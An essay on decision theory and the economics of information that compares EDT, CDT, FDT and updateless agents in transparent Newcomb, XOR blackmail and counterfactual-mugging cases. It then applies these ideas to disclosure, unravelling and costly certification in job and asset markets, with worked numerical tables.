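Yudkowsky and Soares use the value of information to argue for functional decision theory. In their version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box only if she predicts that the agent, on seeing both boxes full, will leave the $1,000 in the first. An EDT agent who sees the million takes both boxes, because her choice no longer gives her evidence about whether the million is there. The predictor foresees this and usually leaves the second box empty. If the agent could not see inside, she would take only the second box and usually get the million, so Yudkowsky and Soares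 conclude that she would pay for a blindfold.

They do not put a price on it, but it is easy to work out. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whether she is forecasting what the agent will do blindfolded or what the agent would do on seeing a full box. The expected winnings are then as follows:

| | Blindfolded | Able to see |
|---|---|---|
| Follower of EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Follower of CDT | $11,000 | $11,000 |
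| Follower of FDT | $990,000 | $990,010 |

The EDT agent would pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold, while the FDT agent would pay up to $10 to have hers removed. Her policy is to leave the $1,000 if the second box is full and take it if the second box is empty. The predictor mistakenly leaves that box empty 1% of the time, and seeing this earns her an extra $1,000, which averages out to $10.

The blindfold is an argument against EDT but not against CDT. A causal agent takes both boxes whether or not she can see into them, so she loses nothing by looking. A theorem by Michael Nielsen, which Pettigrew describes, extends this point to theories that evaluate an act by supposing that the agent performs it and then calculating expected utility. The value-of-information result holds for such a theory only if it is a kind of causal decision theory in which supposing an act means moving each world's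 probability to the worlds that the act would bring about. EDT does not have this form. The complaint against CDT in the transparent problem is instead that it earns only $11,000 either way. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that their argument about information depends on this kind of argument, about how much an agent ends up with.

### When an updateless agent should still refuse

The simplest good reason for an updateless agent to turn down private evidence is that it costs too much. Pettigrew explains that the agent can subtract the price from what the evidence would bring her, even if the price varies from one possible world to another, and compare the result with her other options. Suppose the full answer about A is worth 30 and costs 25, while the tip that is right 80% of the time is worth 14 and costs 5. She would gain 5 from the answer and 9 from the tip, so she should buy the tip. If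 the answer cost 35 and the tip cost 15, she should buy neither.

She may also lose by looking if somebody else responds to it. London and Mohseni credit Hirshleifer (1971) with showing that people can end up worse off because of how others respond to the acquisition of information. Suppose that, as a promotion, a bookmaker offers the bet on A only to customers who have not checked whether A is true. If she checks, she gets no bet and so gives up 20. If he catches only some of those who check, checking is worth 50 times the probability that he misses her, so it is a mistake if he catches more than 60% of them.

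Now suppose the bookmaker doesn't care who has checked, but offers the bet only to customers he predicts would take it whether A is true or false. Assuming that he makes no mistakes, the values by the prior are:

| | He refuses anyone who has checked | He refuses anyone who would decline in some case |
|---|---|---|
| Either agent, without checking | 20 | 20 |
| Updating agent who checks | 0 | 0 |
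| Updateless agent who checks | 0 | 20 |

The updating agent should avoid the information under both rules, because she would decline the bet if she knew that A was false, and the bookmaker knows this. The updateless agent has to avoid it only when the bookmaker responds to the checking itself. Under the other rule, she can check and take the bet whether or not A is true. The drawback is that when A is false, she knowingly takes a bet that loses her 60. She does this for the same reason she pays in counterfactual mugging, and anyone who rejects that reason will think she should not have checked.

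The bookmaker example also shows why telling an agent to disregard unwanted information isn't always enough. Disregarding it helps when others respond to what she does with the information, but not when they respond to her having it.

### When a later self will not follow the policy

An agent may doubt that she will keep to her plan. Neth points out in *Rational Aversion to Information* that Good's argument requires her to be certain that she will update by conditionalising. If she is uncertain, rationality can require her to reject information that is free and relevant.

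Suppose the tip is right 80% of the time, but there is a probability u that she will get confused and react to it backwards, declining the bet when the tip favours A and taking it when it doesn't. Reacting correctly is worth 34, and reacting backwards is worth 1/2 × (−28) = −14, so on average the tip leaves her with 34 − 48u. If u is more than about 0.29, this is less than the 20 she gets from betting without the tip. Few people would react backwards that often, but many have reason to doubt how they would handle a frightening medical result or a rumour about their investments.

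A later self can also break a policy by reasoning well according to a different theory. An agent may judge by her prior that she should pay in counterfactual mugging, but expect to update and refuse if she sees tails. She then has a reason not to look at the coin until she has paid.

The same thing can happen with a mathematical fact. Suppose Omega uses the trillionth digit of pi in place of a coin, and asks for the $100 if the digit is even. The agent has not worked out the digit and gives even and odd a probability of 1/2 each. It seems she should avoid learning the digit, since she might then refuse to pay.

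But the digit could also be useful to know. Suppose someone offers her a separate bet that pays $100 if it is odd and costs $60 if it is even. She could take both deals without knowing the digit, by signing an order for Omega's $100 that takes effect only if the digit is even. Her expected gain depends on what she knows and how she reasons:

| | Bet | Omega's deal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not learn the digit, and signs | $20 | $4,950 | $4,970 |
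| Learns it and updates | $50 | $0 | $50 |
| Learns it and follows the best policy | $50 | $4,950 | $5,000 |

She should pay up to $4,920 to stay ignorant if she expects to update, but up to $30 to learn the digit if she is sure she will follow the best policy. In the second case, she can use the digit for the bet and still pay Omega, as she would have wanted to before she knew it. She then has a reason to stay ignorant only if somebody would penalise her for knowing.

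This may be harder with a digit of pi than with a coin, which could have landed the other way. An even digit of pi could not have been odd, so the agent has to keep giving weight to a case she can prove impossible. She also has to decide in advance which of her acts may depend on what she learns. This trade-off between learning and commitment arises well beyond this example.

### Unusual probabilities

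Agents whose probabilities do not have the standard form may also pay to avoid evidence. London and Mohseni credit Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2008) with demonstrating several such failures. One involves priors that are not countably additive. Normally, if exactly one of infinitely many possibilities must be true, their probabilities add up to 1. Some theorists require this only when the number of possibilities is finite, which lets them describe a lottery in which every positive whole number is equally likely to win, each with probability zero.

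Suppose that if A is true, a number N is drawn from this strange lottery. If A is false, N is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8, and so on. The agent's prior for A is 1/2, so the bet on A is worth 20 to her. But any particular value of N has probability zero if A is true and positive probability if A is false, so whatever value she learns, her probability for A drops to zero and she declines the bet. By her prior, she should pay up to 20 not to learn N. As in the handkerchief example, she knows in advance which way her beliefs will move.

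An updateless agent with the same prior would be glad to know N. Her policy could be to take the bet only if N is greater than 5. If A is true, N is certain to be greater than 5, because the first five numbers have a combined probability of zero. If A is false, the probability is only 1/32. The policy is worth 1/2 × 100 − 1/2 × 1/32 × 60, or about 49. Raising the cut-off always improves the policy slightly, so there is no best one. But even a fairly good policy makes learning N worth nearly as much to her as learning whether A is true.

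Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld also found failures for agents with imprecise probabilities, who use a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Pettigrew describes a rule for such agents called Γ-maximin. The agent calculates each act's expected value under every probability she considers possible, then chooses the act whose lowest expected value is highest.

He applies it to an urn that the economist Daniel Ellsberg made famous. The urn has 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. An agent can bet $1 million on "black or yellow" or on "red or yellow." The probability of black or yellow is exactly 2/3, while that of red or yellow could be as low as 1/3. She therefore bets on black or yellow, with a minimum expected value of about $667,000. Suppose instead that she will learn whether the ball is yellow before she bets. If it is, she wins with either bet.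 If it isn't, she will switch to red, because its probability is at least 1/3 and the probability of black might now be zero. Seen from the start, learning and then choosing amounts to betting on red or yellow, with a minimum expected value of about $333,000. She should therefore be willing to pay up to about $333,000 not to learn whether the ball is yellow.

This agent could avoid the loss by choosing a policy in advance. If she bets on black or yellow whatever she hears, she keeps the minimum of $667,000 and has no reason to pay for ignorance. The one-step proof applies to her because it does not depend on how she ranks her policies. It is a separate question whether she should stick to the policy after hearing that the ball is not yellow. People disagree about the same question in counterfactual mugging.

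### Evidence about who is like you

If Alice follows EDT and plays a prisoner's dilemma against Bob, who reasons in a similar way, she will cooperate because she sees her cooperation as evidence of his. Before she relies on this, she might want to check how closely their choices match.

Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* examines what such agents would give up to find out. He measures Alice's influence on Bob by how much more likely she thinks Bob is to do something if she does the corresponding thing. He also assumes "no prediction", which excludes cases where one of them observes or predicts what the other does. Within these limits, evidence about similarity is mostly like any other evidence.

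In his symmetric example, Alice and Bob can each pay $1 to send the other $3. Each can also press a button that reveals whether their influence on each other is 0.5 or 0.1. Suppose both are equally likely. If Alice pays, she gains 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 when the influence is high and loses $1 − 0.1 × $3 = $0.70 when it is low. She expects to lose $0.10 if she pays without checking, so without the button she would not pay. If she checks and pays only when the influence is high, and Bob does the same, she expects to gain $0.25, so she should press the button if it costs less than $0.25.

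The results are stranger when influence runs in one direction. Finnveden imagines Alice, Bob and Carol in a circle, where Alice may have influence over Bob, Bob over Carol, and Carol over Alice. Each can pay $1 to send $3 to either of the others. Each influence is equally likely to be complete or absent, and for $0.10 anyone can find out which. If Alice doesn't check, her best choice is to send money to Carol. That choice is evidence that Bob will likewise send money to the person who may influence him, who is Alice. Her expected gain is 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

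Alice gains more by checking whether Carol influences her than by checking whether she influences Bob, though one would expect the opposite. If she pays Carol only when Carol influences her, Bob checks whether Alice influences him and sends her money in exactly the cases where her choice makes a difference. This brings her an expected $1.50, which leaves $0.90 after an average payment of $0.50 and $0.10 for checking. If she instead pays only when she influences Bob, Bob is likely to pay only when he influences Carol, which doesn't matter to Alice, and her expected gain is $0.15. Finnveden says he finds the result puzzling.

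Learning about influence does not reduce it on average, as long as what Alice learns does not depend on what anyone in the circle chooses. The reason is close to the conservation of expected evidence, since some findings raise her estimate of the influence and others lower it to match. Learning what someone has already done is different, because once Alice takes her own choice as given, Carol can no longer seem to have any influence over it.

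Under Finnveden's assumption, an EDT agent who updates may also avoid information if it would change whose choices her later ones match, or reveal too much about her bargaining position. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a 50% chance of coming to power, and whoever does can give up 1 so that the other gains 3. Before they know the outcome, a deal to share has an expected value of 1/2 × 3 − 1/2 × 1 = 1 for each. Once Alice learns that she has the power, she can only lose 1 by sharing, so she may back out. In that case, she would have done better, by her prior, to commit to the deal before finding out.

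The able job applicant already knows that she is able, so it is too late for her to protect an agreement with her less able counterfactual self by staying ignorant.

### Paying for good news

An agent can also go wrong by buying evidence she has no use for, because she would like to have it. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with a problem called XOR blackmail. "XOR" means that exactly one of two things is true. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay if he sent her a letter asking for $1,000. The letter states that he sent it because exactly one of these is true: she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and will not pay.

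An EDT agent who receives the letter pays. Given the letter, paying means that she has no termites and refusing means that she does, so she compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000. But the termites were there or not before anyone wrote to her. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say how likely they are. If the probability is 1% and the predictor is never wrong, the two policies compare as follows:

| Policy | Termites (1%) | No termites (99%) | Expected cost |
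|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if the letter comes | Letter comes, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing | $10,000 |
| Pay if the letter comes | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter comes, loses $1,000 | $10,990 |

The expected cost of termites is $10,000 under both policies. A policy of paying adds 0.99 × $1,000 = $990, and in return she only gets the letter when her house is sound instead of when it has termites. CDT and FDT agents both refuse. The CDT agent refuses because paying now cannot remove the termites. The FDT agent recognises that her policy affects when the letter comes, but refuses because it does not affect whether she has termites.

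Defenders of EDT often reply to such cases with the tickle defence. They argue that an agent who is aware of her own inclinations already has whatever evidence her act would give her. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this doesn't help here, because the EDT agent pays even if she knows herself perfectly.

XOR blackmail is also a counterexample to Good's theorem for followers of EDT. An agent who knows that she would pay the blackmailer if she read the letter should spend up to $990 in advance to have it destroyed unread. The letter would be free, true and relevant, since for someone with her policy it proves that the house is sound. She is still better off without it, because she would respond by paying $1,000 for nothing. An updateless agent would not pay, so she has no reason to avoid the letter.

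Paying a pest inspector the same $1,000 could be sensible. If catching the termites early would save $200,000 of the damage, an accurate inspection is worth 0.01 × $200,000 = $2,000. Unlike the blackmailer's letter, which can only change how the agent feels about her house, the inspector's report can change what she does about it. Refusing an inspection for fear of bad news would be a mistake similar to paying the blackmailer, and a homeowner who arranged to hear only favourable reports would be deceiving herself. Any termites would still damage the house, and she would have lost her chance to treat them.

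## Evidence bought to show others

Someone who shows evidence to an observer gains or loses depending on what the observer then believes. The observer may also learn something from seeing no evidence, and how much he learns depends on in which cases she would have shown it. Suppose for now that he knows her policy exactly but not her type, the fact about her that the evidence would reveal. The problem is harder when observers know only how people in general behave.

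### A game about keeping a secret

Scott Garrabrant's card game is the simplest example. Player A receives a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to player B. B then names a probability p that the card is high. A loses p² dollars whatever the card is, so she wants B to think it is low. B loses p² dollars if the card is low and (1 − p)² if it is high. If his true probability for a high card is q, he expects to lose

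(1 − q) × p² + q × (1 − p)²

This is smallest when p = q, so he does best to name the probability he really holds. They play only once. B reasons well about A, but he sits in another room and cannot read her face.

A has four policies, with these losses in dollars:

| Policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show neither card | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Show only a low card | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
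| Show only a high card | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Show either card | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Under the last three policies, B always works out what the card is, because he learns as much from a hidden card as from one on the table. Only the first policy leaves his probability estimate at 1/2.

Now suppose A looks and sees a low card. She loses nothing if she shows it and 25 cents if she hides it, so an agent who updates on what she has seen shows it. B knows that she would, so when she hides a high card, he names a probability of 1 and she loses a dollar. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that before the deal she would want to commit visibly to hiding her card. A follower of UDT hides it without committing beforehand, because by her prior the two cards are equally likely, and the policy of hiding costs her 25 cents with a low card and saves her 75 cents with a high one.

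Demski and Garrabrant call the game equivalent to counterfactual mugging, and the two do have the same structure. A accepts a loss when she holds the low card so that she would have gained had she held the high one. But Omega sets up an odd deal and asks for money, while B only states his honest opinion. Ordinary inference connects the two worlds here, because B knows what A would do with either card. The game is therefore a better model of real secrets than the mugging, although it still requires B to know a lot about A.

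Hiding only some of her low cards gives A part of the benefit of hiding them all. If she shows half of her low cards at random, three quarters of all cards stay hidden, and B assigns a probability of 2/3 to a hidden card being high. A then loses 4/9 on each hidden card, so her average loss is 3/4 × 4/9 = 1/3.

Following other theories that take predictors into account would not lead A to hide a low card. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Is EDT correct?* suggests that a follower of EDT would show it and get a better result at the expense of her counterfactual selves. A follower of TDT as Yudkowsky first described it would also show the card, for the same reason as in counterfactual mugging. Once she has updated on the low card, she expects B to say 1/2 if she hides it and 0 if she shows it.

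### Why secrets unravel

Economists had studied the same difficulty long before, in markets where sellers know more than buyers. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of closed boxes that can each hold up to 100 apples. The seller may leave information off the label but may not lie on it. If the seller promises at least six apples, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. By the same reasoning, the buyer concludes that a box with no label is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that a label allows, the seller does best to print the true number.

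In a smaller example, from *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), pairs of people played a game. A sender sees a whole number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and either reports it truthfully or stays silent. A receiver then guesses the number. The sender earns more the higher the guess, and the receiver earns more the closer it is to the truth. If every sender stayed silent, the best guess would be the average, 3, so senders with a 4 or a 5 would do better to report. The silent senders would then have a 1, 2 or 3, with an average of 2, so senders with a 3 would report too. Silence would then mean 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5, so senders with a 2 would also report. Only senders with a 1 have no reason to report. Economists call this process unravelling, and they call the group of silent senders it breaks up a pool.

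Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gives a proof that does not go through the types one at a time. A salesman has data x about the quality θ of a product, and he sends a report r(x), which may be vague but must be true. He wants the buyer's estimate of the quality to be as high as possible. Since he could always reveal everything, any report he chooses must leave the buyer with an estimate at least as high as the full data would:

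E[θ | r(x)] ≥ E[θ | x] for every x

Averaged over all the data the salesman might have had, each side equals E[θ], the buyer's estimate before hearing anything. Since one estimate is never lower than the other and their averages are equal, the two are equal for every x. The salesman therefore never succeeds in hiding anything that matters to the buyer. The averages are equal because of the conservation of expected evidence. The LessWrong reference entry *Conservation of Expected Evidence* lists older names for this principle, including the law of iterated expectations.

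The proof's inequality need not hold for an updateless agent. It holds for the salesman because he chooses his report after seeing his data, and would never accept a lower estimate than the full data would earn him. A pool can survive only if some type accepts a lower estimate, because the pool's estimate is an average, and some types can look better than they are only if others look worse. Player A accepts a lower estimate when she hides a low card. An agent who updates never will, so she cannot keep her card secret, even if she would have paid to do so before she saw it.

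Secrets can also survive in Milgrom's model if the buyer resolves to ignore all reports, because the salesman then has no reason to make informative ones. Milgrom sets this case aside as unreasonable, since a buyer who receives precise information would want to use it. A's policy of silence doesn't depend on B ignoring evidence. B would believe a low card if he saw one, but A doesn't show it.

Unravelling also depends on what the observer does with the information. According to *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024), the classical argument needs every pool to contain some type that would strictly prefer to reveal itself. The paper studies cases where no type gains by revealing everything, such as a buyer facing a monopolist. Suppose the buyer values a product at 80 or 50 with equal probability. At a price of 50 the monopolist always sells and earns 50, while at a price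 of 80 he sells half the time and earns 40 on average, so he charges 50. A buyer who proved that she valued the product at 80 would have to pay 80, and one who proved that she valued it at 50 would still pay 50. Neither gains by revealing her value, so even an agent who updates loses nothing by staying silent. Under the paper's conditions, there are equilibria without commitment in which the sender comes as close as she likes to the best result that any advance commitment would bring her. An updateless agent has to give something up only where some type would gain by revealing itself.

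In practice, unravelling is often incomplete. In the main sessions of Jin and colleagues' experiment, 324 people played 45 rounds each. Senders reported a 4 or a 5 more than 90% of the time and a 3 more than 80% of the time, but a 2 only 44.5% of the time. Receivers who got no feedback between rounds guessed about 2.2 or 2.3 on average when the sender was silent, so a sender with a 2 did slightly better to say nothing. When receivers learned the true number after each round, their average guess fell to 1.9 and senders disclosed more. *Noisy Certification in a Duopolistic Setting with Loss-Averse Buyers* (2025) reports a harsher response to silence in a market experiment. Buyers bought less often when neither seller showed an available certificate than when no certificates existed, at least where product quality was in serious doubt. People therefore treat silence as bad news, but not always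 as the worst possible news. An observer who knows the agent's policy does not overestimate her when she is silent.

### The price of a certificate

Showing a card is free, but getting a certificate usually costs money. Suppose a worker is equally likely to be able or less able. An able worker is worth 100 to an employer, and a less able worker is worth 50. Employers compete for workers, so each worker's wage equals her expected worth given what employers know. An able worker can pay 10 for a certificate that proves her ability, but a less able worker cannot get one.

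| Policy | Able (1/2) | Less able (1/2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy if able | 100 − 10 = 90 | 50 | 70 |
| Never buy | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Change from refusing | −15 | +25 | +5 |

If she would buy a certificate when able, employers know that a worker without one is less able, and pay 50. If she would never buy one, employers learn nothing from its absence and pay the average of 75. By refusing, she earns 15 less if she is able and 25 more if she is less able. Each case has a prior probability of 1/2, so her expected gain from refusing is 1/2 × 25 − 1/2 × 15 = 5.

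The gain of 5 is also the chance that she is able times the price of the certificate, 1/2 × 10. This is no coincidence. Let q be the prior probability that she is able, H and L the worth of able and less able workers, and f the price. If she buys when able, her average income is

q × (H − f) + (1 − q) × L = [q × H + (1 − q) × L] − q × f

The expression in square brackets is what she gets if she never buys, so refusing gains her q × f, whatever H and L are. The certificate moves wages from one of her possible selves to the other without changing their average, so her only overall loss from buying is the fee. If only one worker in five were able, her able self would give up 30 by refusing, her less able self would gain 10, and the average gain would be q × f = 1/5 × 10 = 2.

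An able worker who updates will buy. She knows she is able, and buying leaves her with 90, while the wage for untested workers is between 50, if employers expect every able worker to buy, and 75, if they expect none to. A follower of EDT or TDT may reason that employers will have foreseen her declining, but even then she gets only 75. So at this price, only an agent who chooses by her prior declines.

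The answer changes as the price rises:

| Price | An able worker who buys keeps | Average if she buys when able | What an able worker who updates does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 74.5 | Buys |
| 10 | 90 | 70 | Buys |
| 24 | 76 | 63 | Buys |
| 40 | 60 | 55 | Depends on what employers expect |
| 60 | 40 | 45 | Refuses |

If the certificate's price is below 25, an able worker gets more by buying it than the pooled wage of 75, so the pool always unravels. Above 25, the pool can hold without any sacrifice, since an able worker who already gets 75 would lose by buying, but it need not hold. At a price of 40, if employers expect able workers to buy, they pay untested workers 50, and an able worker then buys because 60 is more than 50. The worker ends up with less than 75 whether she is able or not, which is the wasteful outcome that Stiglitz described. Once the price is above 50, an able worker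 never gains by buying.

At prices between 25 and 50, an agent can escape this waste without caring about a self who does not exist. If she thinks employers have correctly foreseen her choice, she expects a wage of 75 if she declines and a net income of 60 if she buys. That is reason enough to decline for a follower of EDT, or for a follower of TDT who regards the employers' forecast as an output of her own reasoning. A follower of CDT takes the employers' expectations as fixed and may still buy. The case for refusing is therefore strongest when the price is high. Below 25, the able self loses income by refusing, and as the price falls, her loss grows while the total gain shrinks. At a price of 1, she gives up 24 for an average gain of only 0.5.

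The closest published model to this example replaces the worker with a seller. *How to Sell Hard Information* (Ali, Haghpanah and colleagues, 2022) describes an asset owner who can have an intermediary test the asset and can then pay to show the score to the market. The market cannot tell whether an owner without a score skipped the test or is hiding a bad result. Buyers draw correct inferences, so the average price of the asset is the same in every equilibrium, and the owner loses whatever he pays in fees. He would do better if the market expected him never to use the test, but he cannot commit to that, and the paper calls him "trapped by market expectations". If the market could see whether he had taken the test, he could keep the full value of the asset by not taking it.

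They also work out how much an intermediary can earn from this. If the asset is worth 0 or 1 with equal probability and the test is perfect, owners of good assets are certain to pay any disclosure fee between 0 and 1/2. With a fee just below 1/2, the intermediary earns nearly 1/4 on average. The intermediary can earn more with a noisier test, because some worthless assets get the same fairly good score as valuable ones, and their owners also pay to disclose it. The best such test guarantees the intermediary about 0.32 out of an average value of 0.5. An owner whom the market knew to follow a policy of refusal would keep the full 0.5. This point about refusal is not in their paper, where the owner decides whether to disclose after seeing the score.

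With more than two types of worker, refusing does not simply make the able lose and the less able gain. Suppose a worker's worth is equally likely to be 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50, and a certificate that proves it costs 8. If nobody buys one, everyone is paid the average, 30. Workers worth 50 and 40 gain by buying certificates, which lowers the wage for the rest to 20. Those worth 30 then buy as well, since 30 − 8 = 22 is more than 20, and the wage falls to 15. Workers worth 20 would keep only 12 if they bought, which is less than 15, so the unravelling stops there.

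| Worth | Income after unravelling | Income if nobody buys | Change from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42 | 30 | −12 |
| 40 | 32 | 30 | −2 |
| 30 | 22 | 30 | +8 |
| 20 | 15 | 30 | +15 |
| 10 | 15 | 30 | +15 |

The average gain is 4.8, which is again the probability that she would have bought, 3/5, times the price of 8. The worker worth 30 buys a certificate but gains from a policy of never buying. She buys only because better workers have already left the uncertified group, and after paying for the certificate she earns less than she would have earned without one before they left.

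### When hiding free evidence pays

In the worker example, refusing the certificate saves only its price, so the two policies would be equally good if the certificate were free. In the card game, hiding the card is better even though showing it is free. The examples differ because the agent's payoff depends on the observer's belief in different ways.

Let v(μ) be her payoff, before any costs, when the observer's probability that she is able is μ. The employer's belief stays at the prior q if she never buys, and goes to 1 or 0 if she buys when able. With a price of f in the same units as v, refusing gains her

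[v(q) − q × v(1) − (1 − q) × v(0)] + q × f

The second term is the price she expects to save. The expression in brackets compares her payoff at the prior with her average payoff when the observer learns the truth.

If v is linear, so that equal increases in μ add equal amounts to v, the expression in brackets is zero. The worker's wage, 50 + 50μ, is linear. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2009), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, explain why this leaves a sender indifferent about what the receiver learns. She wants the receiver to think better of her, but she knows that his belief will on average equal the prior, whatever evidence she arranges. They add that she can still lose by sending costly messages.

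If v is concave, so that each further increase in μ adds less to v than the one before, the expression in brackets is positive and she gains by withholding even free evidence. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that disclosing nothing is then optimal at any prior. A's payoff in the card game is −p², which is concave. She gets −1/4 if B's probability stays at 1/2, but an average of −1/2 if it moves to 0 or 1.

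Risk aversion has the same effect. Suppose the worker's utility is the square root of her wage. With a free certificate, her average utility is 1/2 × √100 + 1/2 × √50, or about 8.54, the same as from a certain wage of 72.9. Refusing gives her a certain 75, so refusing is worth about 2.1 to her before she knows her type. If the certificate's price is 10, the benefit of refusing rises to about 6.5, compared with 5 for a worker who cares only about her average income.

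If v is convex, so that each further increase in μ adds more, the observer makes good use of the information and the agent shares in the benefit. In *Signaling Design*, Camboni, Niu and colleagues (2025) distinguish markets where every worker is worth hiring from markets where firms lose money on less able workers even at a wage of zero. Signals serve no social purpose in the first kind of market, but in the second they keep firms from hiring workers who would lose them money. Suppose a worker is equally likely to be able, and worth 100 to a firm, or less able, and do 50 in damage. An untested worker is worth 25 on average, so that is what she gets if she never buys a certificate. If she buys one only when able, she gets 100 minus the price when able, and is unemployed and gets nothing when less able. Judged by the prior, this policy is better than never buying at any price below 50, so an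 updateless worker should then buy the certificate when she is able, although this leaves her less able self without a job.

Camboni and colleagues also find that competition among sellers of signals can make matters worse where everyone is worth hiring. A school with a monopoly gives every student the same signal and takes the surplus in fees. Competing schools attract able students by offering them ways to stand out, and the students waste effort doing so. Some business schools give all their students the same signal by refusing to disclose grades. A single worker who refuses a certificate tries to get the benefit of such an arrangement without a school to enforce it.

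Many payoffs are neither concave nor convex throughout. For example, suppose the employer described earlier pays a fixed wage and hires only applicants whose probability of being able is at least 0.6. A worker with a prior of 1/2 can't get the job without the certificate. But at a prior of 0.7, a worker who refuses a free certificate always gets the job, while one who takes it and shows it if able gets the job 70% of the time. Refusing therefore helps when the prior already meets the observer's threshold and hurts when it doesn't.

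At a prior of 1/2, an imperfect test would be better still. If all the able applicants and two thirds of the others pass, five sixths of all applicants pass, and an applicant who passes is able with probability exactly 0.6. The worker then gets the job five times out of six, instead of half the time. Kamenica and Gentzkow give a similar example, in which a prosecutor can choose any investigation but must report what it finds. The judge starts with a 30% probability of guilt and convicts if that probability reaches 50%. A fully revealing investigation leads to conviction 30% of the time. One that incriminates all of the guilty and three sevenths of the innocent leads to conviction 60% of the time. An agent who chooses by policy may therefore want to control how much a test reveals instead of refusing it.

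### The argument for refusing

The argument below for declining an affordable certificate combines results from economics with a disputed principle of choice. It applies to an agent whose payoff is linear in the observer's belief.

1. Under any policy, the observer's belief about the agent's type equals the prior on average. This is a standard result, the conservation of expected evidence, for an observer who knows her policy and shares her prior. If they disagree about the prior, the calculation changes.
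2. Her payoff before costs is linear in that belief. This is an assumption about the case. It holds where competition makes wages equal to expected worth.
3. Every policy therefore brings her the same average payoff before costs, and the best policy by her prior is never to pay for evidence. This follows from the first two premises, and both Kamenica and Gentzkow and Ali and colleagues obtain results of this form.
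4. If the price is low enough, the type that the evidence favours gains by buying it once she knows what she is. This is the standard unravelling argument of Grossman and Milgrom, with a price added.
5. What the observer pays a silent agent depends on what this particular agent would have done if the evidence had favoured her. This is an assumption. Economic models require observers to be right about how each type behaves, but applying the requirement to one person's policy is a new step.
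6. An agent should do what the best policy by her prior prescribes, even after she has learned her type. This is the central principle of updateless decision theory, and philosophers dispute it.
7. So an agent whom the evidence favours should decline it, although buying it would leave her better off. This conclusion is new, and no published source seems to draw it.

The conclusion extends to free evidence if her payoff is concave, but if it is convex, the third step fails and she may have to buy the evidence.

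An economist could accept the first four steps and conclude only that workers would be better off if they could bind themselves in advance. The principle of choosing by the prior gives an able worker a reason to decline the certificate now, without a binding agreement. But it does so only with the fifth premise, because otherwise her own policy would not affect the wage for untested workers. If employers expect able workers in general to buy the certificate at a price of 10, they set that wage at 50. Refusing would then cost her able self 40 without benefiting her less able self. The argument also leaves open whether her silence deceives the employer, who under these assumptions pays what a silent worker is worth on average.

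## What the observer must know

The argument for refusing an affordable certificate assumes that an employer's treatment of a worker who shows no certificate depends on what that worker would have done if she were an able worker. Most employers cannot find that out. An employer may know only how able workers generally behave, or may never have wondered why some applicants have no certificate.

The effect of refusing is different in each case. Suppose again that a worker is equally likely to be able, and worth 100, or less able, and worth 50, and that a certificate of ability costs 10. Compared with buying the certificate when she is able, a policy of never buying changes her income as follows:

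| What the employer does | If she is able | If she is less able | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works out her own policy | −15 | +25 | +5 |
| Assumes that she buys when able, as other workers do | −40 | 0 | −20 |
| Draws no inference from silence | −15 | 0 | −7.5 |

The last employer pays every uncertified worker 75. A less able worker gets that wage whatever she would have done if she were able, so refusing certification when able protects nobody. When employers overlook a missing certificate, an able worker loses less pay by refusing to get one, but she also no longer has a reason to refuse.

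### Predicting one person's policy

An employer need not read her policy perfectly. Suppose he predicts it correctly with probability r, whichever policy she has, and trusts his prediction. He pays a silent worker 75 if he thinks she would always refuse and 50 if he thinks she would buy when able. A policy of refusing is then worth

75r + 50(1 − r) = 50 + 25r

and a policy of buying when able is worth

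1/2 × 90 + 1/2 × [50r + 75(1 − r)] = 82.5 − 12.5r

Refusing is better if r is above about 0.87. In counterfactual mugging, Omega only had to be right slightly more than half the time, because it offered a hundred times what it asked for. An employer who allowed for his own mistakes would pay the two groups more similar wages, so he would have to be even more accurate. If workers were split evenly between the two policies, he would have to be right about 93% of the time.

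For an employer who trusts his predictions, the general condition at a price of f is r > 1 − f/75. Accuracy must exceed 68% at a price of 24 and about 98.7% at a price of 1. The threshold in the card game is lower than the second of these. Player A should hide a low card if B predicts her policy correctly more than 7/9 of the time, or about 78%.

### Does the game have to be repeated?

One commenter on Garrabrant's card game wrote that they would show the low card if the game were truly unique, for example if B's memory of it were erased afterwards. The commenter argued that in real life, A's choice would affect how B and the people close to him reason about her in later games.

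Repetition gives A an ordinary reason to hide a low card. Suppose she gets a new card each round, and once B has seen her show a low card, he assumes she always will. Hiding a low card costs her 25 cents now but keeps her average loss in later rounds at 25 cents instead of 50, so it pays if she expects more than one further round. A follower of CDT would do the same. B can also judge her by her record, without any insight into her mind. If she always showed low cards, the probability of her showing no card in ten rounds would be 1 in 1,024.

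Such a record helps only someone whose type keeps changing, such as a firm that sells products of varying quality. Jin and colleagues mention a model by Grubb (2011) in which a sender holds back good news because disclosing it would make later silence harder to explain. But a worker who is able this year will probably be able next year too, so she cannot expect a later round in which she is less able and benefits from having declined the test.

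The commenter's position combines two objections. If A would show the card because a stranger could not predict her in a single game, she doubts the premise that B can predict her. If she would show it even to someone who had predicted her perfectly, she rejects choosing by the prior, so no fact about B would change her mind.

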